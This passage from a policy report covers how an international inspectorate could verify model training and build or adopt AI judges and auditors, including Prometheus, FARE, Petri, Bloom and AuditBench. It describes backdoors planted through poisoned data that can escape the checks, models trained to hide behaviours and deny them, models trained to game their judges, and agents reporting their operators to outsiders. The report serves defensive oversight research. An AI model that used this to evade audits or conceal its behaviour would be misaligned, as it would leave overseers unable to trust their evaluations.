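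Both rules cover only parameters, so they miss a good deal of foreign influence. Upstage trained Solar Open on 19.7 trillion tokens, 4.5 trillion of which were synthetic text generated with an earlier Upstage model and other open models. It also sorted fine-tuning questions by difficulty, using some answers from GLM-4.5-Air, the model it was accused of copying. Naver fine-tuned a small Qwen model to filter its Korean training documents for quality. None of this is improper, but it can pass on the other models' traits, so an inspectorate would have to record every model used to write, score or filter a model's training data.

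Some Korean critics thought the ministry was asking the wrong question. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the right to modify and run a model independently is what matters. That standard is reasonable for a government that mainly fears losing access, but it would not satisfy a state that suspected a backdoor, because a state can hold a generous licence without knowing what the parameters do.

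Naver later showed that it could replace the disputed vision encoder. In June 2026, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* described an encoder that the company had trained from random parameters. The encoder has 637 million parameters, about 2% as many as a 32-billion-parameter language model. For text-only work, an inspectorate in Naver's position could remove the encoder, which would be even easier than replacing it.

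### The contest after Naver

Motif Technologies, another startup, took the vacant place. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry dropped it in August, after one round, despite strong results on global benchmarks. According to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*, the first and fourth teams were only 2.4 points apart on the experts' 35-point assessment and 5 points apart on the users' 25-point one. Originality therefore probably did little to decide this round.

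By October the ministry was evaluating the three remaining teams again and expected to name two finalists in February 2027. It had also conceded that rapid progress elsewhere had changed the competition since it set the 95% goal. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a second programme, for frontier models, due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) explains that most of that money will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that participating companies must match the government's investment. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the first project had also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The original contest will continue, with more emphasis on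 industrial uses.

An inspectorate could run into the same difficulty. The stricter its rule on borrowing, the fewer shortcuts it has when its evaluator falls behind.

### Evidence that a suspicious state could check

The Korean experts were judging companies from their own country and could read the logs in reasonably good faith. An inspectorate's member states would be less trusting. In most of the technical work on this problem, a company proves to a regulator how it trained a model. In this case, the inspectorate would give the proof and the states would check it.

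Comparing finished models, as Sionic AI did, can expose a copy only if the checker has the original, so it cannot rule out that a model was built from one a laboratory never released. Publishing the training data and code, as the developers of Apertus did, lets anyone search the data for problems, but does not prove that the model was trained on that data.

Saved checkpoints make that link, because the states can re-run the training between two of them, as they could with OpenEuroLLM's Prelude. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this method, known as proof of learning. A spot check is more likely to miss tampering that affects less of the training. Prelude has about 500 stretches between checkpoints, and re-running ten at random would reveal tampering about 65% of the time if 50 stretches had been altered, but 2% of the time if only one had.

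Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a model. They contribute two techniques, one that commits the developer to a random seed and one that detects whether the model has recently trained on a given passage. An inspectorate could use them like this:

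1. Before training, it fixes its data and code and gives the states a hash of both. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string.
2. The states then jointly supply a random number, the seed, which nobody could have known when the inspectorate fixed the data.
3. Published software uses the seed to generate the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data.
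4. During training, the inspectorate saves checkpoints and sends the states a hash of each one, so that it cannot replace them later.
5. Afterwards, the states generate the starting parameters again from the seed, check that they match the first checkpoint, re-run a few stretches and test the rest for the claimed data.

The third step would establish whether training started from random numbers, which the Korean ministry had to infer from reports and logs. If the first checkpoint matches the seed, it consists of fresh random numbers, and nobody can have hidden an existing model in it. The remaining checks then have to show that honest training turned that checkpoint into the finished model.

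The test for the claimed data works because a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on, so it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. Suppose the model's loss on unseen text falls from 2.31 to 2.30 between two checkpoints. On passages that the inspectorate says it used in between, the loss should fall further, perhaps to 2.25. If it also falls only to 2.30, the model probably never trained on them. The states need only run the model on a sample of passages, which takes much less computation than training, so they could test all 500 stretches and re-run only the suspicious ones. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known against proof of learning.

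But the states can test only for passages they have. They can detect that a listed document is missing or that a suspected one is present, but they cannot search for one they don't know about. A few hundred documents that plant a backdoor, all placed in one stretch of training, could well escape both the test and the re-runs. Small changes may also go undetected because the states must allow for rounding differences between machines. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh at Stanford showed how to remove those differences by training at higher precision and recording how borderline results were rounded, though only for small models. Even a flawless record of training does not prove that a model is clean, because outsiders can plant material in openly collected web text to influence the models that train on it.

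Fine-tuning is far easier to prove than pretraining. The 100-million-token example at the start of this report took 42 GPU-hours, so every member state could repeat it in full. An inspectorate that fine-tuned an open model could therefore account fully for its own contribution, and doubts would centre on the base model.

An inspectorate might, however, keep its evaluator's fine-tuning data secret so that companies could not tailor their models to it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines a way to check a training record without revealing it. The developer gives the checker only hashes and loads the actual data and checkpoints onto a computing cluster that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes and runs the checks, and the checker never sees the files. Both sides would have to inspect the cluster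 first, so an inspectorate would need one that all its members were willing to trust.

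## Prometheus and its successors: turning an open model into a judge

An inspectorate can get its own judge most cheaply by fine-tuning an open model to score answers. University groups and companies have done this since 2023, in one case with only eight chips. Their judges apply written criteria fairly well, and the best are very good at finding the faulty step in a calculation. They do much worse when a verdict depends on knowledge that the base model lacks. They may also pick up biases from the base model, or from any model that helped write the training examples.

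### How Prometheus learned to score

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) developed Prometheus to replace GPT-4, then the usual choice for scoring long answers, for reasons an inspectorate would recognize. OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 worked and could change it without warning, and scoring 16 models on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000.

The training data for Prometheus started with 50 handwritten scoring rubrics. Each rubric named a criterion, such as whether an answer is formal enough to send to one's boss, and described what would earn each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded the 50 rubrics to 1,000 and wrote 20 tasks for each. For every task, it wrote a reference answer that deserved a 5 and five other answers, one meant to deserve each score, with an explanation of each score. This produced 100,000 examples. Every score appeared equally often, and good answers were about as long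 as bad ones, so the judge could not learn to favour a common score or a long answer.

In each example, the judge sees the task, the answer, the rubric and the reference answer, and learns to produce the explanation and then the score. The team fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on eight A100 chips. No example could exceed 4,096 tokens, so one pass over the data with the 13-billion-parameter model takes at most

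6 × 13 billion × 100,000 × 4,096 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the A100 speed assumed earlier for checking Prelude, that is about nine hours on the eight chips.

The team also trained versions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter judge, each with one ingredient missing. The full version's scores on unfamiliar rubrics had a correlation of 0.85 with the intended scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.75 without rubrics, 0.67 without explanations and 0.63 without reference answers. A judge given a good answer does not have to solve the task itself, so an inspectorate would get more from a small judge if its experts wrote a reference answer for every test, which is slow work.

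Prometheus's best-known result overstates how well it scores answers. Its scores correlated at 0.897 with human markers' scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the test had only 45 items and left out mathematics and programming. On three larger sets of answers, Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.47, while two rounds of GPT-4's own scores for the same answers correlated at between 0.84 and 0.95. People did prefer Prometheus's explanations to GPT-4's 59% of the time. When they rejected one, it was mainly because it was too critical.

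Another of the team's judges was trained on only 12 broad criteria. It beat Prometheus on new answers scored by the same 12 criteria (0.52 against 0.47), but predicted people's general preferences less accurately than the Llama model it started from. Narrow training would suit an inspectorate with a fixed rulebook, as long as nobody used the judge for anything else.

### Scores and comparisons in one model

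Prometheus could score only one answer at a time, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) therefore paired up the five existing answers to each task, which gave ten pairs per task and 200,000 in all. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of how the answers in each pair differed.

Training one model on both kinds of data worked poorly. The team got better results by training two copies of the base model separately and then blending their parameters:

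merged model = α × scoring model + (1 − α) × comparing model

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The released models used a refinement of this formula. With the larger base model, Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, the merged judge's average correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for joint training. Its choices between two answers matched people's 79% of the time, compared with 75% for joint training.

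On one benchmark, Prometheus 2 reached a correlation of 0.56 with human scores, up from 0.45 for the original. It nearly matched Claude 3 Opus (0.57) but fell short of GPT-4 (0.68), both frontier models in early 2024. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 can only give scores from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. A general frontier model will use a ten-point scale or a checklist if the prompt explains it, but an open model trained on one or two formats tends to lose that flexibility. An inspectorate that changed its scoring system would probably have to retrain its judge.

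Developers do not always choose a free specialist judge over a commercial one. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that India's BharatGen project used the Prometheus team's evaluation software to compare small models in English and Hindi, but chose GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. Prometheus had easily beaten an earlier version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023.

### Learning from known answers

A judge that learns by imitating GPT-4 will generally repeat GPT-4's mistakes. Researchers have since found ways to train judges without a teacher. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the change from prompting a general model, to fine-tuning on examples, to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last method, the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, software compares the verdict with a known correct one, and training makes the judge more likely to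 reason in the ways that led to correct verdicts.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, used a simpler version of the same idea. Their judges, called FARE, come from the American software company Salesforce and learned from 2.5 million samples. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets that people or frontier models had labelled. To make most of the rest, the team took questions with known answers and had 12 models from six families write up to 20 responses to each, which software sorted into right and wrong. It also inserted errors into correct software commands, much as an inspectorate might plant security flaws in programs. Training then repeated four steps:

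1. The judge writes four verdicts, with reasons, on every sample in a large batch.
2. Software discards the wrong verdicts and keeps one correct verdict at random. If all four are wrong, it drops the sample.
3. The judge trains on the verdicts that remain, beginning with the samples it got right most often.
4. The updated judge starts on the next batch.

No outside model writes the reasoning in these steps, which is attractive for an inspectorate worried about inherited bias. But the software checks only the verdict. If the judge guesses at random between two answers four times, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of being right at least once, and it will then train on whatever reasons it invented for that guess. That matters if a state contests a finding and asks to see the judge's reasons.

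The larger FARE model has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active per token. If each sample has 2,000 tokens of material and 500 of verdict, training on all the samples would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and writing the trial verdicts would add about half that. At the speed Meta got with Llama 3.1 405B, the total is about 150 GPU-hours. Generating text is much less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take 1,500 GPU-hours, or $3,000 at $2 an hour. By comparison, the larger Apertus model took six million GPU-hours.

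### Where the specialists win

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce compared their judges with three other models: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, from which they trained the larger judge; the bigger gpt-oss model; and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. In JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, the judge must pick the correct one of two answers and pick it again after the answers swap places, so guessing scores 25%. In ProcessBench, it must find the wrong step in a mathematical solution. When2Call tests whether the judge can tell when an AI system should use a tool, and VerifyBench-Hard tests whether it can match an answer to a reference answer. All scores are out of 100.

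| Benchmark | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
| ProcessBench | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| When2Call | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |

Fine-tuning closed nearly the whole gap between gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5 on ProcessBench, but only about a fifth of it on JudgeBench. This is probably because training can improve a model's ability to check a solution line by line, while choosing the correct answer to a hard question requires something close to knowing it. The two FARE models beat GPT-5 on When2Call, but their training data included a companion set from the same benchmark, so that lead may not carry over to other tests of tool use.

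FARE-20B also outscored the other specialised judges in the comparison, including the larger J1-70B, which scored 60.0 on JudgeBench. But gpt-oss-120B, a general model with no special training as a judge, beat all of them on that benchmark. It was run on a setting that allows little reasoning, so it could probably have scored higher. An inspectorate choosing between a bigger base model and more elaborate training should therefore try the bigger model first, at least for expert content.

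Specialised training helps most with narrow jobs that general models do badly. For example, gpt-oss-120B scores only 32% at judging the quality of test cases for computer programs. FARE-20B scored 12 points higher than its base model on the same task, and another round of training on 15,000 code comparisons added 10 more. A judge like this could review the tests that an inspectorate's evaluator writes.

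Newer work suggests that several old weaknesses remain. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), AI judges are badly overconfident, can change their verdict when the order of the options changes, and can be fooled by a single token. The most accurate judges write many long critiques, which makes them expensive to run. Training on large amounts of data seems to reduce the sensitivity to order, as the Salesforce team found when it trained FARE-8B.

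A developer can also train a model to score highly with a particular judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judges got increasingly high scores from those judges, while their scores from a stronger judge started to fall. Models trained against judges that reason before deciding scored very well with the stronger judge too. This is only partly reassuring because the stronger judge was also an AI model, and tricks that worked on the training judges might have worked on it as well. A lab could train a model against a copy of the inspectorate's judge, which is another reason to keep at least the judge's final parameters secret.

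### Singapore's version of Apertus

AI Singapore, a national research programme, has shown that one public body can specialise a model built by another. In February 2026 it released an adaptation of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus for Southeast Asia, part of its SEA-LION family. Featherless' *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) describes training on 6.4 million instruction-response pairs in languages including Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Burmese. The adapted model can also call tools. If the pairs average 500 tokens, the training took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of what the Swiss used to pretrain the model.

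Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the programme chose Apertus because it is one of the few truly open models, which matters when researchers need to know exactly what data went into it. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that AI Singapore has also built versions of SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. AI Singapore made the earlier versions described in *SEA-LION* (2025) by continuing the pretraining of Llama and Gemma models and then fine-tuning them.

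SEA-LION is a general assistant, so it provides little evidence of how well Apertus would work as a judge. It is more useful for showing that the base model can be replaced. An inspectorate's lasting asset would be its rubrics and expert-scored transcripts, which it could use to train a new judge whenever a better open model appeared.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Language models tend to rate their own writing too highly. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models, tested on tasks from Epoch's own work, preferred their own output to better work by people. An inspectorate can avoid the most direct form of this bias by never letting a model judge itself. Bias towards models that learned from the judge, or from the same source, is harder to avoid.

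Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate "student" copy of a small base model on each set of answers. Two students then answered the same test questions, and the models that had served as their teachers judged which answers were better. If the judges were fair, a student would win about equally often whichever teacher was judging.

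The team measured the bias as follows:

bias = (win rate with own teacher judging − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

The average is over the two teachers, and the final figure is the mean of the two students' results. With Mistral 7B as the base model, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. This would result if each student won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. The figure was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large effects involved Gemini, so the size of the problem evidently depends on which models are compared.

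The bias weakened as the relationship between judge and teacher became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the student's teacher | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for an inspectorate. It might train its judge on explanations written by an American model, while a lab under inspection has trained its own model on outputs from the same source. The judge may then favour that lab, although neither model was made from the other. Because most developers don't disclose their training data, the inspectorate might never learn of the connection.

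The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they could not reliably recognise them. When asked to pick them out, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the bias between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. An inspectorate could therefore have a separate model rewrite answers before the judge sees them, and ask the judge whether a protocol contains a particular step instead of whether it is good.

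Li and colleagues also tried correcting the verdicts directly. On comparisons that people had already judged, GPT-4 wrongly chose its own student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected that student. Extra instructions in the prompt did not reduce this gap, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points. This is a strong reason for an inspectorate to keep a stock of expert-scored answers that never go into training.

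### Shared mistakes

Two models can share blind spots without any known family connection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would match on 68% of questions. If they actually match on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

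Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge and a good model will both tend to get answers right. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and generally weaker for larger judges.

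In one example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of the questions correctly and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge had greatly overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order. A Chinese judge that ranked a weaker Chinese model above a stronger American one would cause an inspectorate serious trouble, even if the error was unintentional.

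EuroLLM's developers averaged the scores of three judges from different companies, which is a natural remedy but works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. The study shows only a correlation, and the models are now old. Still, if three judges from three countries agree that a model is harmless, the inspectorate should not count that as three independent opinions.

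### Traits hidden in a teacher's outputs

A student can copy a teacher's style, which is visible in its answers, but it can also acquire a trait from outputs that seem to contain no trace of it. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. A student trained on the remaining numbers may then name that animal as its favourite.

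In one of their trials, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its responses, against 9% before training. But the figure dropped to 13% when the researchers removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples. The effect appeared only with LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, which an inspectorate could easily afford to do.

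It now looks as though a trait can pass between a teacher and a student with different base models, though early experiments suggested that they had to share one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a trial in which a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the trait travels largely through patterns specific to one model's internal workings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer even between models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or architecture.

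Using a teacher from a different family should therefore weaken the effect without ruling it out. Training on numbers may also be less relevant here, since a judge learns from explanations in ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which covert influence through such text crossed between model families. A tendency to excuse one company's models is very different from a favourite animal, and might transfer more or less easily. An inspectorate could not rule out that transfer by reading the teacher's explanations and finding nothing wrong.

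### How much independence fine-tuning buys

Fine-tuning would give an inspectorate a judge that nobody could withdraw or change, and member states could repeat the fine-tuning to check it. The inspectorate could also keep other companies' models out of the scoring. Experts would score real transcripts, and the judge would generate its own reasoning, as in FARE. If each transcript took half an hour, 10,000 of them would take three people about a year. That is far fewer than FARE's 2.5 million samples, but the 15,000 code comparisons made a clear difference to a judge that already had general training. Software could supply many more examples wherever a test has a known answer.

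None of this would make the base model independent. FARE's base models came from OpenAI and Alibaba. Apertus has a much cleaner record, but the FARE results suggest that training it as a judge would not make up for its weakness in science.

Fine-tuning is cheap enough that an inspectorate could train the same judge on a Chinese model, an American model and Apertus, and send every disagreement to a human expert. A backdoor or national bias in one model would then have a good chance of causing a disagreement. The experts should also check a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree, because all three could make the same mistake.

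## Petri, Bloom and joint government tests: what running an evaluation demands of a model

An inspectorate could fine-tune its own judge for a few thousand dollars of computing. An auditor is harder to obtain because it has to stage whole situations for its target. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published two tools, Petri and Bloom, that use AI models for this work. A network of government institutes has jointly run similar tests. The strongest evaluators in nearly all of this work were closed commercial models, although some of the difficulties stem more from tools and access than from the evaluator's ability.

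### One run of Petri

Petri is open-source software that connects an auditor, a target and a judge, and the user chooses a model for each role. A run starts from a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of what to test. For the first release, in October 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI agents that come across wrongdoing at work will report it to outsiders. A run of that kind goes roughly like this:

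1. A researcher writes the instruction: the target works for an invented company and will find evidence of wrongdoing among routine papers.
2. The auditor plans the test. It writes the target's system message, the standing instructions that tell a model what its job is, and invents some tools, such as one for searching files and one for sending email.
3. Posing as an employee, the auditor asks the target to summarise some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
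4. The target calls the file tool. There are no files, so the auditor writes them on the spot and puts the incriminating memo deep in the pile.
5. The target answers or acts, and the auditor responds. If the conversation is leading nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else.
6. The judge reads the transcript and scores it, and people then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

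According to its documentation, the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, allows up to 30 turns per conversation and supplies 38 characteristics for the judge to score. The judge marks each from 1 to 10 and gives written reasons that cite particular messages.

In the whistleblowing tests, several models tried to report the company. They did this much less often when the system message gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the company's leaders were not involved. But some also reported plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, so they may have been following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm. The researchers learned this by changing one feature of the scenario at a time. An inspectorate would need the same controls before drawing conclusions about a model's tendencies from a high score.

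Compute is a minor obstacle. If the auditor and the target each write 1,000 tokens a turn, a full run of 170 instructions produces about 10 million tokens. At the speeds Scher and Thiergart give for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of that size would need roughly 40 GPU-hours to serve as both auditor and judge, or $80 at $2 per GPU-hour. This assumes the software doesn't reprocess the whole conversation at every turn.

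The demands on the model itself are heavier. The auditor must be good at using tools, because everything it does in Petri, from sending a message to inventing a file, is a tool call. Tool use is a weak point of Apertus 1.5. The auditor must also be willing to write unpleasant things, and OpenEuroLLM's Prelude has no refusals to train away. Meridian Labs warns that companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so an inspectorate that rented its auditor could lose access for doing its job, a problem it would avoid by owning the model.

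### Which models audit and judge

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as auditors, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as judges. Each auditor ran 181 instructions on each target, and every judge scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Of the targets, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. In the first release, which covered 14 frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out narrowly ahead of GPT-5.

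A company's tool had thus ranked that company's own model first or joint first twice in a row. The ranking may well be right, but models tend to favour their own writing and that of related models, and a government that disliked the result would quickly point this out. Using judges from three rival companies is a sensible precaution, though all three are American.

Anthropic has since released a third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. Anthropic said the move would help people see Petri's results as neutral. The transfer makes the software more independent but leaves the choice of models to the user, and the examples in Meridian Labs' documentation still use one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge. An inspectorate could readily adopt the software but would still have to find models to use with it.

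Petri is for exploring. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released two months later, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how it might show itself.
2. A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system message.
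3. A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and supplying the results of any tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. To validate this measure, the developers instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways and ran Bloom on each, alongside the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

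The developers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models judge them. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.93. Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave both an advantage.

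Gupta and colleagues found "OSS 120b", presumably OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, to be one of the less suitable judges. In the Salesforce comparison, the same model had beaten every specialised judge at picking the correct answer from two. Recognising a correct answer is evidently a different skill from recognising manipulation in a long conversation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such models may need much more guidance, and fine-tuning on transcripts scored by experts is one way to provide it.

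Judges also differ in consistency. When they scored the same transcript five times, Claude models almost never changed their score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot on some behaviours. An inspectorate with an inconsistent judge would have to average several scores, and a state could fairly ask why its first score was worse than the others.

The choice of model matters at least as much for writing the questions and running the conversations as for judging the results. When Bloom's developers had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. In another trial, the target model had instructions to become increasingly cheerful. On average, it scored only about one point above the normal model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points above when the other models did.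 An inspectorate that relied on GPT-5 for this test would have concluded that the target hardly showed the behaviour. Yet the developers had the impression that GPT-5 was best at simulating complicated technical settings, such as programming work, while Opus 4.1 was better at drawing a model out in conversation. No single model was the best auditor for everything, so an inspectorate that trains only one should expect it to be weaker at some tests.

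### Looking for behaviour that somebody has hidden

In most tests, nobody knows what the evaluator ought to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another is inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

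The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. It could question the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on every target with each set of tools. The table gives the average success rate for some of the tool sets.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
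|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of messages that the target wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier Petri runs on the target | 30.9% |
| Replies after a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the target out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to keep the secret. They worked only in batches, with a second model writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the investigator reading through the results. When the investigator was left to use the same techniques one prompt at a time, it did no better than with plain chat, and it never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The second model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so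 the improvement from 35.5% to 58.0% came entirely from better software, which is good news for an inspectorate that has to use a mid-sized model.

More information could also make the investigator worse. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged. The tool meant to make targets more honest led some of them to confess to faults they didn't have, and an inspector who believed such a confession would wrongly accuse the company.

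Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The team trained each half against confessing in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised confession. The success rate was highest for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, averaging 51.3% across tools. For models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, the rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models most resemble what a careful cheat would build. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that even these may be too easy, because such narrow training leaves clearer traces in a model than a tendency that develops gradually does.

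Repeated runs can partly make up for a low success rate. On one group of targets, an investigator using plain chat found a bias against AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. If that is the true rate, 16 runs have a 64% chance of at least one success. But they also produce 160 guesses, nearly all wrong, that somebody has to check. A tool like Bloom could do much of the checking, since it can measure how often a model shows any of the guessed behaviours. Thinking of the right hypothesis was the hard part throughout. On one target, the investigator saw signs that the hidden behaviour involved programming contests but still asked only generic questions about puzzles.

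In one case that bears directly on backdoors, a target only praised users who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through plain chat, and tools that examine the model's internal activity didn't help. But when the investigator had the target write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like those in its training data. The investigator then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the targets with the milder training. An inspectorate could use the same method on any base model it was considering adopting.

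All three of the best tools need more access than an ordinary customer gets. The current version of Petri switches off the option to choose the opening words of the target's reply, because many frontier models no longer allow it. An inspectorate with a copy of the target's parameters could use all of these techniques, so the access an agreement guarantees may matter more than the choice of auditor.

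### Governments testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as it is now called, includes government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test covering ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later exercise and found none.

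The language test is the simpler of the two larger exercises. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). A third model and human annotators each judged whether every answer was acceptable. The third model disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

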